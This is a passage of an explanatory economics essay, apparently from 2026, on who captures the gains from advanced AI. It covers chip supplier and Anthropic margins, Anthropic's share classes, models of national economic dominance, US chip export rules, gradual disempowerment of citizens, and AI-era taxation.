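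Better evidence would come from comparing how much research AI does at each company. Anthropic's figure of 26 percent counts work that Claude can mostly complete from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that Anthropic encouraged its competitors to publish similar numbers. If a rival's share were rising just as quickly, Anthropic's lead in automation would be only months, and the rival could soon have the same feedback loop.

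## Who keeps the profits from better AI

A better model brings lasting profit only if rivals can't match it. Suppose the leading developer spends $2 to do a task and the next best seller spends $5. The leader can charge just under $5 and keep almost $3. Once the rival can also do the task for $2, each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, so the price falls toward $2 and customers get nearly the whole saving.

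The leader's earnings depend on how long its lead lasts. If customers buy a million of these tasks a month and the rival needs six months to catch up, the leader earns about $18 million, enough to pay for a training run that cost $15 million. If the rival needs only four months, the leader earns $12 million and never recovers the full cost.

Faster progress doesn't necessarily increase the leader's profits. If both developers become ten times as efficient, the task costs the leader 20 cents and the rival 50 cents. The leader is as far ahead as before in percentage terms, but it can keep at most 30 cents per task and has to sell ten times as many tasks to earn the same amount.

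An AI developer can charge much more for tasks that no rival's AI can do. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that an hour of programming would cost about 30 cents from Anthropic's agents and $30 from a person. A developer without competitors could charge almost $30 for that work. Todd thinks fierce competition from open models usually keeps prices below the value of the work.

Competition between developers passes savings to customers only if there are enough chips. If two developers can each do a task at a cost of $2, but together can do only half the tasks customers want at that price, the price stays above $2. Whoever controls the chips keeps the difference. A developer that rents its chips may lose that profit to the chips' owner when the contract ends.

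### Chips and memory

Chip and memory suppliers currently keep far more of each dollar of revenue than Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. The table compares operating margins, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax.

| Company | What it supplies | Operating margin, latest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Memory | 80% |
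| Nvidia | Chip designs | 67% |
| TSMC | Chip manufacturing | 59% |
| Anthropic | AI models | −3% |

Nvidia earned $77.5 billion in operating income on revenue of $115.8 billion. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, among others. Its more advanced processes account for 79 percent of its silicon wafer revenue (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*).

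SK hynix's profit growth over the past year is hard to explain without economic rent. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose 328 percent in a year and its operating profit 632 percent, which implies that its costs rose by only about 60 percent. Most of the extra revenue must therefore have come from higher prices and more valuable products, not from making more memory.

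In the past, high memory prices led to new factories and then to a glut. *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business* (Hsiao, 2026) suggests that long-term contracts are replacing this cycle, at least for now. SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 and has already promised more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term agreements with 14 major customers. These agreements protect large buyers, but newcomers have to compete for the remaining capacity.

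Nvidia similarly reserves its suppliers' capacity. Its supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia expects its gross margin, which subtracts only the direct cost of what it sells, to fall from about 75 percent to 71 or 72 percent next quarter. That margin would still be very high, but Nvidia depends on powerful customers. The largest cloud companies and similar buyers account for 56 percent of its data centre revenue, and some of them design their own chips.

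### Cloud companies and AI developers

Much of an AI developer's revenue can go to its suppliers. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 58 percent of its revenue, up from 48 percent in the previous quarter, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Anthropic blamed the fall in its margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs significantly more than compute under its long-term contracts.

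A cloud company with spare chips can capture part of the gain from better models. But it has to pay for the chips, and the largest cloud companies now spend so heavily on data centres that it's hard to know what they will eventually earn.

Cloud companies also resell Anthropic's models. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic records these sales gross. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud marketplace and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic still counts $100 as revenue. Its profit is the same as if it had counted $80, but its profit margin looks lower.

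Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The loss includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and share-based pay, Anthropic's margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent.

Competition may not have eliminated Anthropic's rent, even though the company's profits are low. Before Anthropic published its accounts, the data firm PitchBook (2026) estimated the company's gross margin at about 44 percent in the second quarter. If that was roughly right, Anthropic kept about 44 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, then spent most of that on research, training and other costs. It might be very profitable for a few months if it stopped building new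 models, but rivals would soon catch up.

There are some signs of price competition. Lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is only 3.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, which was about twelve times its revenue a year earlier.

The larger risk for Anthropic's owners is what the company has promised to spend. It has committed about $895 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year after September 2026. At the third-quarter rate, its revenue would be $68 billion a year. If competition pushed its prices down, Anthropic would still owe most of the $895 billion, although it can leave some contracts at short notice. If demand kept growing and compute became scarcer, the contracts could protect it from higher compute prices.

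### Lower prices and what users gain

A developer may charge as much for its newest model as it did for the last one, while the price of last year's capability falls quickly. Based on the rough estimates in earlier sections, if efficiency triples and chip rents fall by 30 percent every year, a task that costs $1 today will cost about 23 cents in a year and 5 cents in two. If chip rents rise by 30 percent instead, the cost will still fall to about 43 cents after a year.

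These figures are based on the assumption that running a model gets cheaper as fast as training one, which may be wrong. They also depend on sellers passing on the savings. Even when each task gets cheaper, a customer who uses AI more or switches to a better model may pay more in total.

*Consumer surplus* is the difference between what something is worth to buyers and what they pay for it. In Todd's example, a task costs 30 cents. Someone who would otherwise have paid a programmer $30 for it gains $29.70, while someone who would have paid only $1 gains 70 cents.

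Most users' gains must be much closer to the second case. If every dollar that customers paid Anthropic in the third quarter had replaced $100 of human work, the total would have been $1.7 trillion, or about a fifth of US GDP for the quarter. A gain that large would show up in the productivity statistics. Customers probably use AI for many things they would never have paid a person to do, and they spend time checking the results.

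When the customer is a business, competition in its own market determines how much of the saving it keeps. The first accounting firm to use AI can charge its old fees and keep what it saves on costs. Once other firms have the same tools, fees should fall and the gain should pass to their clients. A firm keeps more if it has something that rivals can't buy from an AI developer, such as a licence, exclusive data or a trusted name.

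### Using the best model instead of selling it

A developer might earn more by using its best model to run its own businesses. Instead of charging an accounting firm a few dollars for AI, it could do the accounting work itself and collect the whole fee. This is a modern version of Hanson's UberTool, an imaginary company that keeps its best tools for its own use.

Competition limits what the leading developer can earn this way. If accountants charge $30 for a task that the leader's model can do for $2 and a rival's model can do for $5, the leader might at first charge close to $30. But other accounting firms can buy the rival's model, and once they do, the price will fall towards $5. The extra profit lasts only while existing firms are slow to adopt AI or rival models can't do the work.

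Secrecy could prolong a developer's lead, and patents could prolong it further. If a model discovered a valuable drug, its developer could hold the patent on it for years after other models had caught up. The developer would probably prefer that to selling the discovery for the price of the compute.

However, a developer that enters an industry needs customers, licences and often factories or local staff. The businesses that buy its models may switch to another supplier if they think the developer wants to replace them. The developer also has to take chips away from paying customers or its own research, and it gives up more by doing so when chips are scarce.

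So far, developers mainly sell access to their models. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charging for the tokens its models process, and a smaller part from subscriptions. Anthropic's enterprise AI venture has also bought a consultancy, according to a headline alongside The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The consultancy would be little more than a sales team if it helped clients adopt Claude, but Anthropic would be closer to entering a new industry if the consultancy used Claude to do clients' work for them.

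There is better evidence that companies are moving into their suppliers' or customers' businesses within the AI industry. OpenAI has designed its own chip, and Anthropic is building dedicated infrastructure to replace expensive short-term compute. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. If these moves succeed, each company could keep some of the profit that now goes to others.

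### Larger firms and central control

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), argues that AI could also concentrate economic power among the firms that use it. Erik Brynjolfsson, of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, worked on the study of young workers' jobs discussed earlier.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig start from a 1945 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planning couldn't work because useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A distant executive doesn't know, as a shopkeeper does, which customers like peppermint ice cream. The executive also couldn't make sense of every shop's information if it all arrived at once. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens both obstacles because it can turn local knowledge into data and process far more of it than a person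 could.

Their model compares a company whose headquarters owns all the assets with one whose local managers own them. Headquarters can coordinate the assets, which makes everyone's effort more productive. But managers work harder at learning their local market if they own the assets, because they can still use what they've learned if they fall out with headquarters.

Let *m* be the number of times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the assets. Let *a* be the share of that effort's value that the manager could get without headquarters' help. If there are N similar managers and headquarters can keep track of K of them, central ownership is more efficient whenever

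m > (N/K) × (1 + a × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

Take a chain of 100 cafés in which *a* is 0.5. If headquarters can keep track of only 20 cafés, the condition requires *m* to be above about 7.6. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, *m* has to be above only about 1.5. (Central ownership can also be more efficient below these values, for example if headquarters' own effort matters a great deal.)

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from older information technology. In the 1980s, the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest US retailers now have more than 40 percent of the market, up from less than 15 percent in the 1970s. Across the US private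 sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

This is consistent with their argument but doesn't prove it, because retail chains also grew for other reasons, such as cheaper imports and bulk buying. National concentration can also rise while local competition increases, for example when a chain opens a shop in a town that had only one. Research that links concentration to spending on information technology is more relevant. Firms that invested heavily in the technology grew mainly in sales, not in number of employees. If AI continues this pattern, a firm with very few workers could control a large part of a market.

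Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe conditions that favour local control. Some knowledge is hard to turn into data, especially about unusual cases and individual tastes. Local decisions are better when there is no time to consult the centre, as in high-speed trading, or when conditions change quickly. People may insist on a human judge or doctor, and laws may require one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these cases to become less common as AI improves, though perhaps not steadily.

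AI can also spread knowledge to small firms. An independent café might use it for the purchasing, forecasting and legal work that once required a head office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could make decentralisation practical where it wasn't before, but they expect central control to prevail where coordination matters a lot. Small firms lose one of their main disadvantages if the best models are cheap and available to everyone, but a large firm's advantage grows if it can combine AI with data that nobody else has.

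### Who owns Anthropic, and who controls it

If developers make large profits, their shareholders will receive them. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public in November 2026 and another $26 billion privately to seven companies, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The seven were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC. Five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, so some of their money will probably come back to them as payment for compute.

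Anthropic has separated the right to profits from the right to vote. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares. Members of the public can buy Class A, which carries ordinary votes. Class N, which Amazon, Google and other business partners hold, has the same claim on profits but generally no votes. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the general vote and no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds a share that lets it elect most of the board. Employees other than the founders hold Class E, which carries votes only on limited matters.

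| Holder | Approximate share of the stock | Directors it can elect, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | None |
| Google | 13.4% | None |
| Seven co-founders | 10% | Three |
| Buyers in the public offering | 6% | None |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% | None |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Four |

The figures for the founders and the public are rough calculations from the number of shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, but they could give away even more and keep their majority vote, so spreading the income from their shares does almost nothing to spread control.

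A pension fund that bought every share in the public offering couldn't elect a director while the founders agreed with one another. According to the filing, Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". If most of the founders can't agree, their joint share of the vote is cast the way Class A shareholders vote. The founders lose that joint share if their group has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

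Shares that give founders extra votes are common. Lichtenberg notes that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Supporters usually argue that these shares let founders ignore pressure for quick profits. This matters for a company that may spend years asking investors to be patient, as The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to do. The disadvantage is that shareholders can't replace founders who make bad decisions.

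The trust limits the founders' power because they can't elect a majority of the board. But the existing trustees choose new ones, so neither shareholders nor the public can vote trustees out. Together, seven founders and four sitting trustees can fill almost the whole board, though one of the trust's seats requires additional approval.

Suppliers have some influence through their contracts rather than through votes. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make up to $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, and that Broadcom has offered up to $42 billion in loans at 9 percent interest to help pay for its chips. Anthropic can add the interest to the debt, in which case each $1 billion borrowed would grow to about $1.5 billion in five years. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't mean any supplier has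 used them to pressure Anthropic. They would matter most if Anthropic ran short of money, because a lender could then demand new terms that an ordinary shareholder could not.

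## How power could shift between states, and between states and citizens

A government can gain power from an AI company's success without owning the company. It can tax the profits, buy the best models for its armed forces and forbid sales to rival countries. One developer's lead could therefore become a national lead. In the past, other countries have usually caught up by copying, so whether that lead would last depends largely on whether they could do the same with AI.

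### When a country's lead stops fading

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, models a contest between two blocs, a leader and a follower. A "decisive economic advantage" is a self-reinforcing lead that keeps growing and that the follower couldn't close with any policy it could realistically adopt. It doesn't mean the leader can force other countries to obey.

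The model compares the blocs on the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Better AI encourages wider use, which produces data and experience that improve the AI. Better AI and wider use both raise income, and part of the extra income pays for more hardware, which allows still wider use. The follower shrinks the lead by copying the leader's methods, adopting AI itself and building its own data centres.

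When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, the two main equations are

yearly change in the quality lead = (L × lead in use) − (a × quality lead)

yearly change in the lead in use = (D × quality lead) − (b × lead in use)

L measures how much the leader learns from using AI, and D how much better AI increases its use. The rates at which the two leads would shrink by themselves are a and b. (Leads are in logarithms, so a given lead always means the same ratio between the blocs.) The follower can't catch up if

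L × D > a × b

Suppose each lead would shrink by about 20 percent a year on its own, so a and b are both 0.2 and a × b is 0.04. If L and D are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below 0.04, and the leader's advantage fades. If both are 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the advantage grows. In this model, the size of the initial lead doesn't affect whether the advantage grows or fades.

If hardware is scarce, the outcome depends on how much of its extra income the leader spends on hardware. A shortage slows the leader down, but it can also protect the leader from a follower that can't afford to build as much.

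Sytsma illustrates the model with four scenarios, all of which start with the same six-month head start.

| Scenario | Quality lead by itself | L | D | Income gap over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | Shrinks about 25% a year | 0.05 | 0.1 | Closes |
| Stable gap | Shrinks about 15% a year | 0.2 | 0.4 | Persists but stays limited |
| Development flywheel | Shrinks about 20% a year | 0.9 | 0.9 | Becomes very large |
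| Intelligence explosion | Grows about 10% a year | 0.1 | 0.1 | Becomes very large |

In the last scenario, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it. This requires much less than fitting years of progress into months. In the "stable gap", only the shortage of hardware limits the lead. L × D is 0.08, well above the threshold of about 0.02, so the lead would keep growing if hardware were plentiful.

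Sytsma also ran 4,000 simulations with input values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In another 28 percent, the gap was still widening, but the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher. In the remaining 21 percent, the gap tended to close. Lengthening the head start from three months to two years made hundredfold gaps more common but barely changed how often the follower caught up.

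These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew the growth rate of the quality lead evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so in roughly 2,500 of the simulations the lead grew by itself from the start. Those simulations produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, only 82, or about 5 percent, produced a gap that large. The upper limit of 0.5 also depends on the simplifying assumption that a quarter of the extra speed from automated AI research would remain after copying.

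In the model, a country can gain a lasting advantage without recursive self-improvement, but extreme dominance is rare without it. The model leaves out trade, alliances and military responses, and assumes that AI can replace human workers completely. If lagging countries caught up faster as the gap grew, even a lead that would otherwise keep growing would eventually level off, though perhaps at a very high level.

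Sytsma then tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest measures restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains. They prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-reinforcing AI, but in only 12 percent of cases with it. Acting earlier raised the 12 percent figure to about 25 percent.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

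In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that a country might come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. Once machines can do all the work, growth can speed up as an economy gets bigger, so a large economy grows faster than a small one.

Suppose one bloc has 60 percent of world output and the rest of the world has 40 percent. Each one's growth rate is proportional to its output, starting at 30 percent a year for the larger bloc and 20 percent for the rest. The larger bloc's share rises to 69 percent after two years and 86 percent after three. The formula can't hold for long, because it makes the larger bloc's output infinite a few months later. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

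A country could also pull ahead while growing at a constant rate, if every other country grew more slowly. For example, a country that produces a quarter of world output would increase its share every year if it grew 30 percent a year while everyone else grew 3 percent.

| Year | Leader's output | Rest of the world's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| 5 | 93 | 87 | 52% |
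| 10 | 345 | 101 | 77% |
| 14 | 984 | 113 | 90% |
| 20 | 4,751 | 136 | 97% |

The leader reaches half of world output in a little under five years and nine tenths in about 14. Over 20 years, the ratio of its output to everyone else's grows about 105-fold, which is close to Sytsma's hundredfold threshold. The other countries' output still rises 51 percent in 14 years, but they have far less influence over what the world economy produces and on what terms.

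It would be hard to keep growth rates so far apart for so long. If the rest of the world started growing at 30 percent one year after the leader, the leader's share would stop rising at about 30 percent. With a four-year delay, it would stop at 46 percent. Followers' public models currently trail the best ones by months, but building factories and robots would take longer than copying software.

Davidson also finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Other countries could train models on answers from the leading country's models, take apart its robots, or spy on its laboratories. To stop them, the leading country's government would have to block many profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson thinks a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home.

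Trade also makes the example harder to sustain. If the leader spent a tenth of its income on imports, it would buy 98 units' worth in year 14, when the rest of the world would produce only 113. Demand on that scale would raise the prices of foreign goods, and other countries' incomes would grow much faster than 3 percent. The leader could avoid this only by importing very little.

But no country makes everything it needs. To make advanced chips on its own, the United States would have to replicate what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A leading country that produced over half of world output would still have over half afterwards, and might accept the loss if it expected to recover quickly. A leading country with less than half would face a larger bloc that could keep trading without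 it.

The United States has about a quarter of world output today, but together with its allies it has more than half. Davidson therefore considers a bloc of allies more likely than a single country to outgrow its rivals. A country that led in AI might also reach half alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. (The share can't literally rise eightfold from 25 percent, but the ratio of US output to everyone else's could go from 1:3 to 8:3.)

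Foreigners can also own part of a country's output. Suppose a country produces half of world output, 80 percent of that goes to owners of capital, and foreigners own 30 percent of the capital. Then 12 percent of world output goes to foreign owners, which leaves the country's residents with 38 percent. Foreign owners may get little control with this income, as Anthropic's share structure shows, and a government could tax or seize their assets. The leading country can also gain from foreign ownership if its companies buy factories abroad.

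Davidson expects much of the new manufacturing to happen outside the United States even if American AI is far ahead, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. For example, an American AI might teach German workers to build robots in an existing German factory. The manufacturer might keep most of the gain if several AI companies competed for its business.

Shortages of minerals and energy could also slow the leader. Its output rises 39-fold in 14 years, so even if AI cut the energy needed per unit of output by three quarters, the country would need about ten times as much energy. Countries with spare energy, copper or other scarce materials could raise their prices. If the leader spent a fifth of its income on imported resources, a fifth of its gains would go to the exporters, so income would spread, but mostly to countries that own scarce resources.

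In the very long run, space could offer far more energy than the Earth, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches us. Davidson points out that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming these resources first. If a country with 90 percent of world output claimed 90 percent of the solar system's energy, its rivals could copy all its technology and still have far smaller economies.

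Rivals may act before any of this happens. Davidson's essay sets military action aside, but Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyber operations. That gives rivals a reason to threaten or attack early. In the 30 percent example, they would have almost five years before the leader reached half of world output, and they could cut off its supply of machines or minerals long before resorting to force. Faster growth would leave them less time to respond but make the danger more obvious.

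A dominant bloc might also split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the other 25. Countries that foresee this may prefer not to form a bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

Davidson considers it possible but unlikely that a single company could do the same. It would need a temporary monopoly on the best AI and about $1 trillion of physical capital that could double every month. Nine doublings would give it $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion owned by the rest of the world. Davidson originally expected such capital to take about a year to double at first. At that pace, the same growth would take nine years, and other companies would have time to catch up. Governments would also have strong reasons to intervene.

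### Control of chips

Countries can already slow their rivals' AI development by restricting their access to chips. No country controls the entire supply chain. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips in the United States, TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from ASML, and SK hynix supplies memory from South Korea. But the US government can restrict sales around the world because its export rules cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

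The United States has tightened these controls, with interruptions, since October 2022, but in January 2026 it eased them for some chips. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 became eligible for case-by-case review, whereas the government had previously presumed that it would refuse them. Exporters had to meet strict conditions, such as third-party testing in the United States.

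Chinese companies could also use chips outside China. In May, Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether they had obtained Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, responded with guidance that exporters need a licence to supply chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips go (BIS, 2026). Chinese companies could still rent chips that someone else owned.

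A rule on renting computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

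The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed that also accounts for the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores roughly 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 of them. Renting that many at $2 an hour each would cost about $13 million a year, which is tiny by the standards of frontier developers. Operators can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over several linked data centres. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

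It's too early to measure the effect on Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to at least 12 months if it loses all overseas computing. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes pressure from both the rule and American developers' crackdown on distillation.

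Moonshot has an interest in how governments see the rule, but its estimate is plausible. Training efficiency and the world's AI compute have both been growing roughly threefold a year. A developer that kept up with better methods but stopped adding chips would therefore take about twice as long to make the same advance.

The real effect could be larger, because losing rented chips is worse than failing to add more, and a company with less compute can run fewer experiments to find better methods of its own. It could also be smaller, because China has chips at home and the US government, which has changed its policy several times in the past two years, may grant some licences. Strict controls also give China more reason to develop its own chip industry, which would eventually weaken American control.

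These controls are similar to the ones Sytsma tested, except that the leader is using them on the follower. In the model's terms, they make the leader's advantage shrink more slowly. They could therefore preserve a lead that would otherwise have faded, even if they did nothing to speed up American research.

### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier developer, but Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands each supply something that the leading developers can't easily replace. A country that only buys AI depends much more on competition among the sellers.

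Hosting data centres gives a country only limited control over them. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers would pass them on to China. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement doesn't apply to qualifying buyers with American headquarters, although exporters must report the sales. An American cloud company can therefore install chips in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. Malaysia could still gain jobs, tax revenue and some say over land and electricity, but the US government would have more influence over who used the chips.

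Countries that buy AI could also lose tax revenue to the countries that sell it. Suppose a company pays a worker $50,000 a year, and the government collects $15,000 of that in income tax. The company replaces the worker with a foreign AI service that costs $5,000. Its profit rises by $45,000, and a 25 percent tax on that brings in $11,250, so the government loses a quarter of its revenue from the job. If a monopolist charges $45,000 for the same service, profit rises by only $5,000 and the tax on it is $1,250. Most of the gain goes abroad, and the government must also support the unemployed worker.

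Open-weight models would help, because nobody could withdraw them. The November rule formally rescinded most of an earlier American rule, including its export classification for model weights. But a country still needs chips to run the models, and it depends on foreign companies to release new models.

### Governments that need their citizens less

A country can become more powerful while its citizens lose power. Davidson suggests that a country could more easily outgrow the rest of the world if a small group had seized control of it and used obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. Such a group could block sales that spread technology, even if those sales would make the population richer. In a democracy, companies and voters would probably resist such restrictions.

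Citizens can lose power without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them to work, pay taxes, and staff the army and the civil service. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to educate people, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights.

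An example shows how AI could change the part that depends on taxes. Suppose national income is 100, workers receive 60 of it, and the government taxes wages at 30 percent and capital income at 20 percent.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 12 |
| Tax from capital | 8 | 32 |
| Wages' share of the tax | 69% | 27% |

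The government's revenue rises from 26 to 44 even though workers earn a third less. Strikes also put less pressure on the government. Before AI, a general strike would stop wages and most income from capital, because factories and offices needed people. If machines can keep working during a strike, the government could lose all the tax from wages and still collect more than it used to.

AI could replace the people who carry out a government's orders. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can apply a harsh law leniently. AI systems might do neither, and could help a government detect protests before they grow. Elections might continue, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to matter less if AI systems draft the laws and politicians can't follow how the government works.

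Redistribution would replace people's lost income but not their bargaining power. If most people live on government payments funded by AI profits, they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this gives the state economic leverage over its citizens.

### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with "rentier states", which live largely on income from resources such as oil. Their governments need little tax from citizens and can use that income to keep the army and powerful families loyal. Saudi Arabia fits the pattern well, since its government doesn't tax citizens' wages and citizens can't vote it out.

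Other countries fit this pattern less well. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a stable democracy. Botswana has held regular elections while depending heavily on diamonds. Venezuela chose its governments in competitive elections for about four decades while depending largely on oil, and became authoritarian only later. Evidently, resource income alone doesn't determine a country's politics. The institutions a country has when the money arrives probably matter a great deal, which is somewhat reassuring for today's democracies.

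Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large new source of income, but it doesn't show whether one can survive when the government doesn't need its people's work. Most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay substantial taxes, so the government receives oil money in addition to what it gets from workers.

Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates but have almost no political rights, so doing necessary work isn't enough to give people power. Their power also depends on how hard they are to replace, and the government can send home a worker who protests and hire another. This complicates the historical argument but makes the prediction about AI look bleaker, since AI would make nearly everyone easier to replace.

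AI income also differs from oil income because an AI company might threaten to put its next data centre in another country, whereas an oil field can't move. A government that relied on a few such companies for most of its revenue would depend on their owners and managers instead of its workers. Power might then shift from citizens to companies more than to the state. An oil-rich ruler also still needs human soldiers, but a ruler with capable enough military AI might not.

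Laws and habits can protect people even when the government doesn't need them. Pensioners, for example, no longer work, and many pay little tax, yet they have great political influence in most democracies because they vote. But they live among working relatives who expect to retire one day, and they benefit from institutions that working people also defend. Nobody has seen how well those protections hold when most voters are economically unnecessary.

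*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption needs defending, because workers who lost their jobs early could still vote, and the economy would still need most other workers. Workers could demand limits on automation or a share of the profits while a strike could still do serious damage.

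Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make such limits hard to keep. A country that insisted on human soldiers and officials might fall behind one that didn't, and companies could spend some of their AI profits on lobbying. How much time citizens have to respond therefore matters a great deal. If wages fell from 60 to 20 percent of income over 40 years, voters would have about ten elections, but they might have only one if AI progress compressed the change into five years.

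This shift in power has hardly begun. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US income has stayed around 60 percent for over a century, and AI has not yet clearly reduced it. Governments in rich democracies still depend on their workers, so citizens still have the bargaining power that, according to the argument, they will lose.

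## What policy could change about who gains

Voters could use the bargaining power they still have to decide who shares in the gains from AI. Most proposals would redistribute income after companies have earned it. Others would change how many companies compete for it, or how fast AI improves.

### Taxes

A government that mainly taxes wages loses revenue as the labour share falls, and raising the tax rate can't make up the loss for long. Korinek and Lockwood show in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that as capital's share of output approaches 100%, the most a government can raise by taxing wages falls towards zero as a share of output.

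They would rely on consumption taxes instead. Suppose a government adds 25 percent to the price of everything people buy. A worker who earns $100 can then buy only $80 worth of goods, the same as under a 20 percent tax on wages. An owner with $100 of savings can also buy only $80 worth, so the tax works like a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth, but investing more is as worthwhile as before. If the government returns the money as an equal payment to everyone, people who spend less than average receive more than they pay in tax.

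The weakness of this tax is that owners pay only when they spend, so someone who reinvests almost everything pays very little while controlling a growing fortune. Korinek and Lockwood would tax capital itself if AI systems or a few extremely rich people owned most of it and consumed little of what it produced. In their simplest model, the best rate is about 4 percent a year, the rate at which people discount the future. In another example, where capital earns 20 percent a year and people care more about keeping their consumption steady over time, the best rate is about 11 percent.

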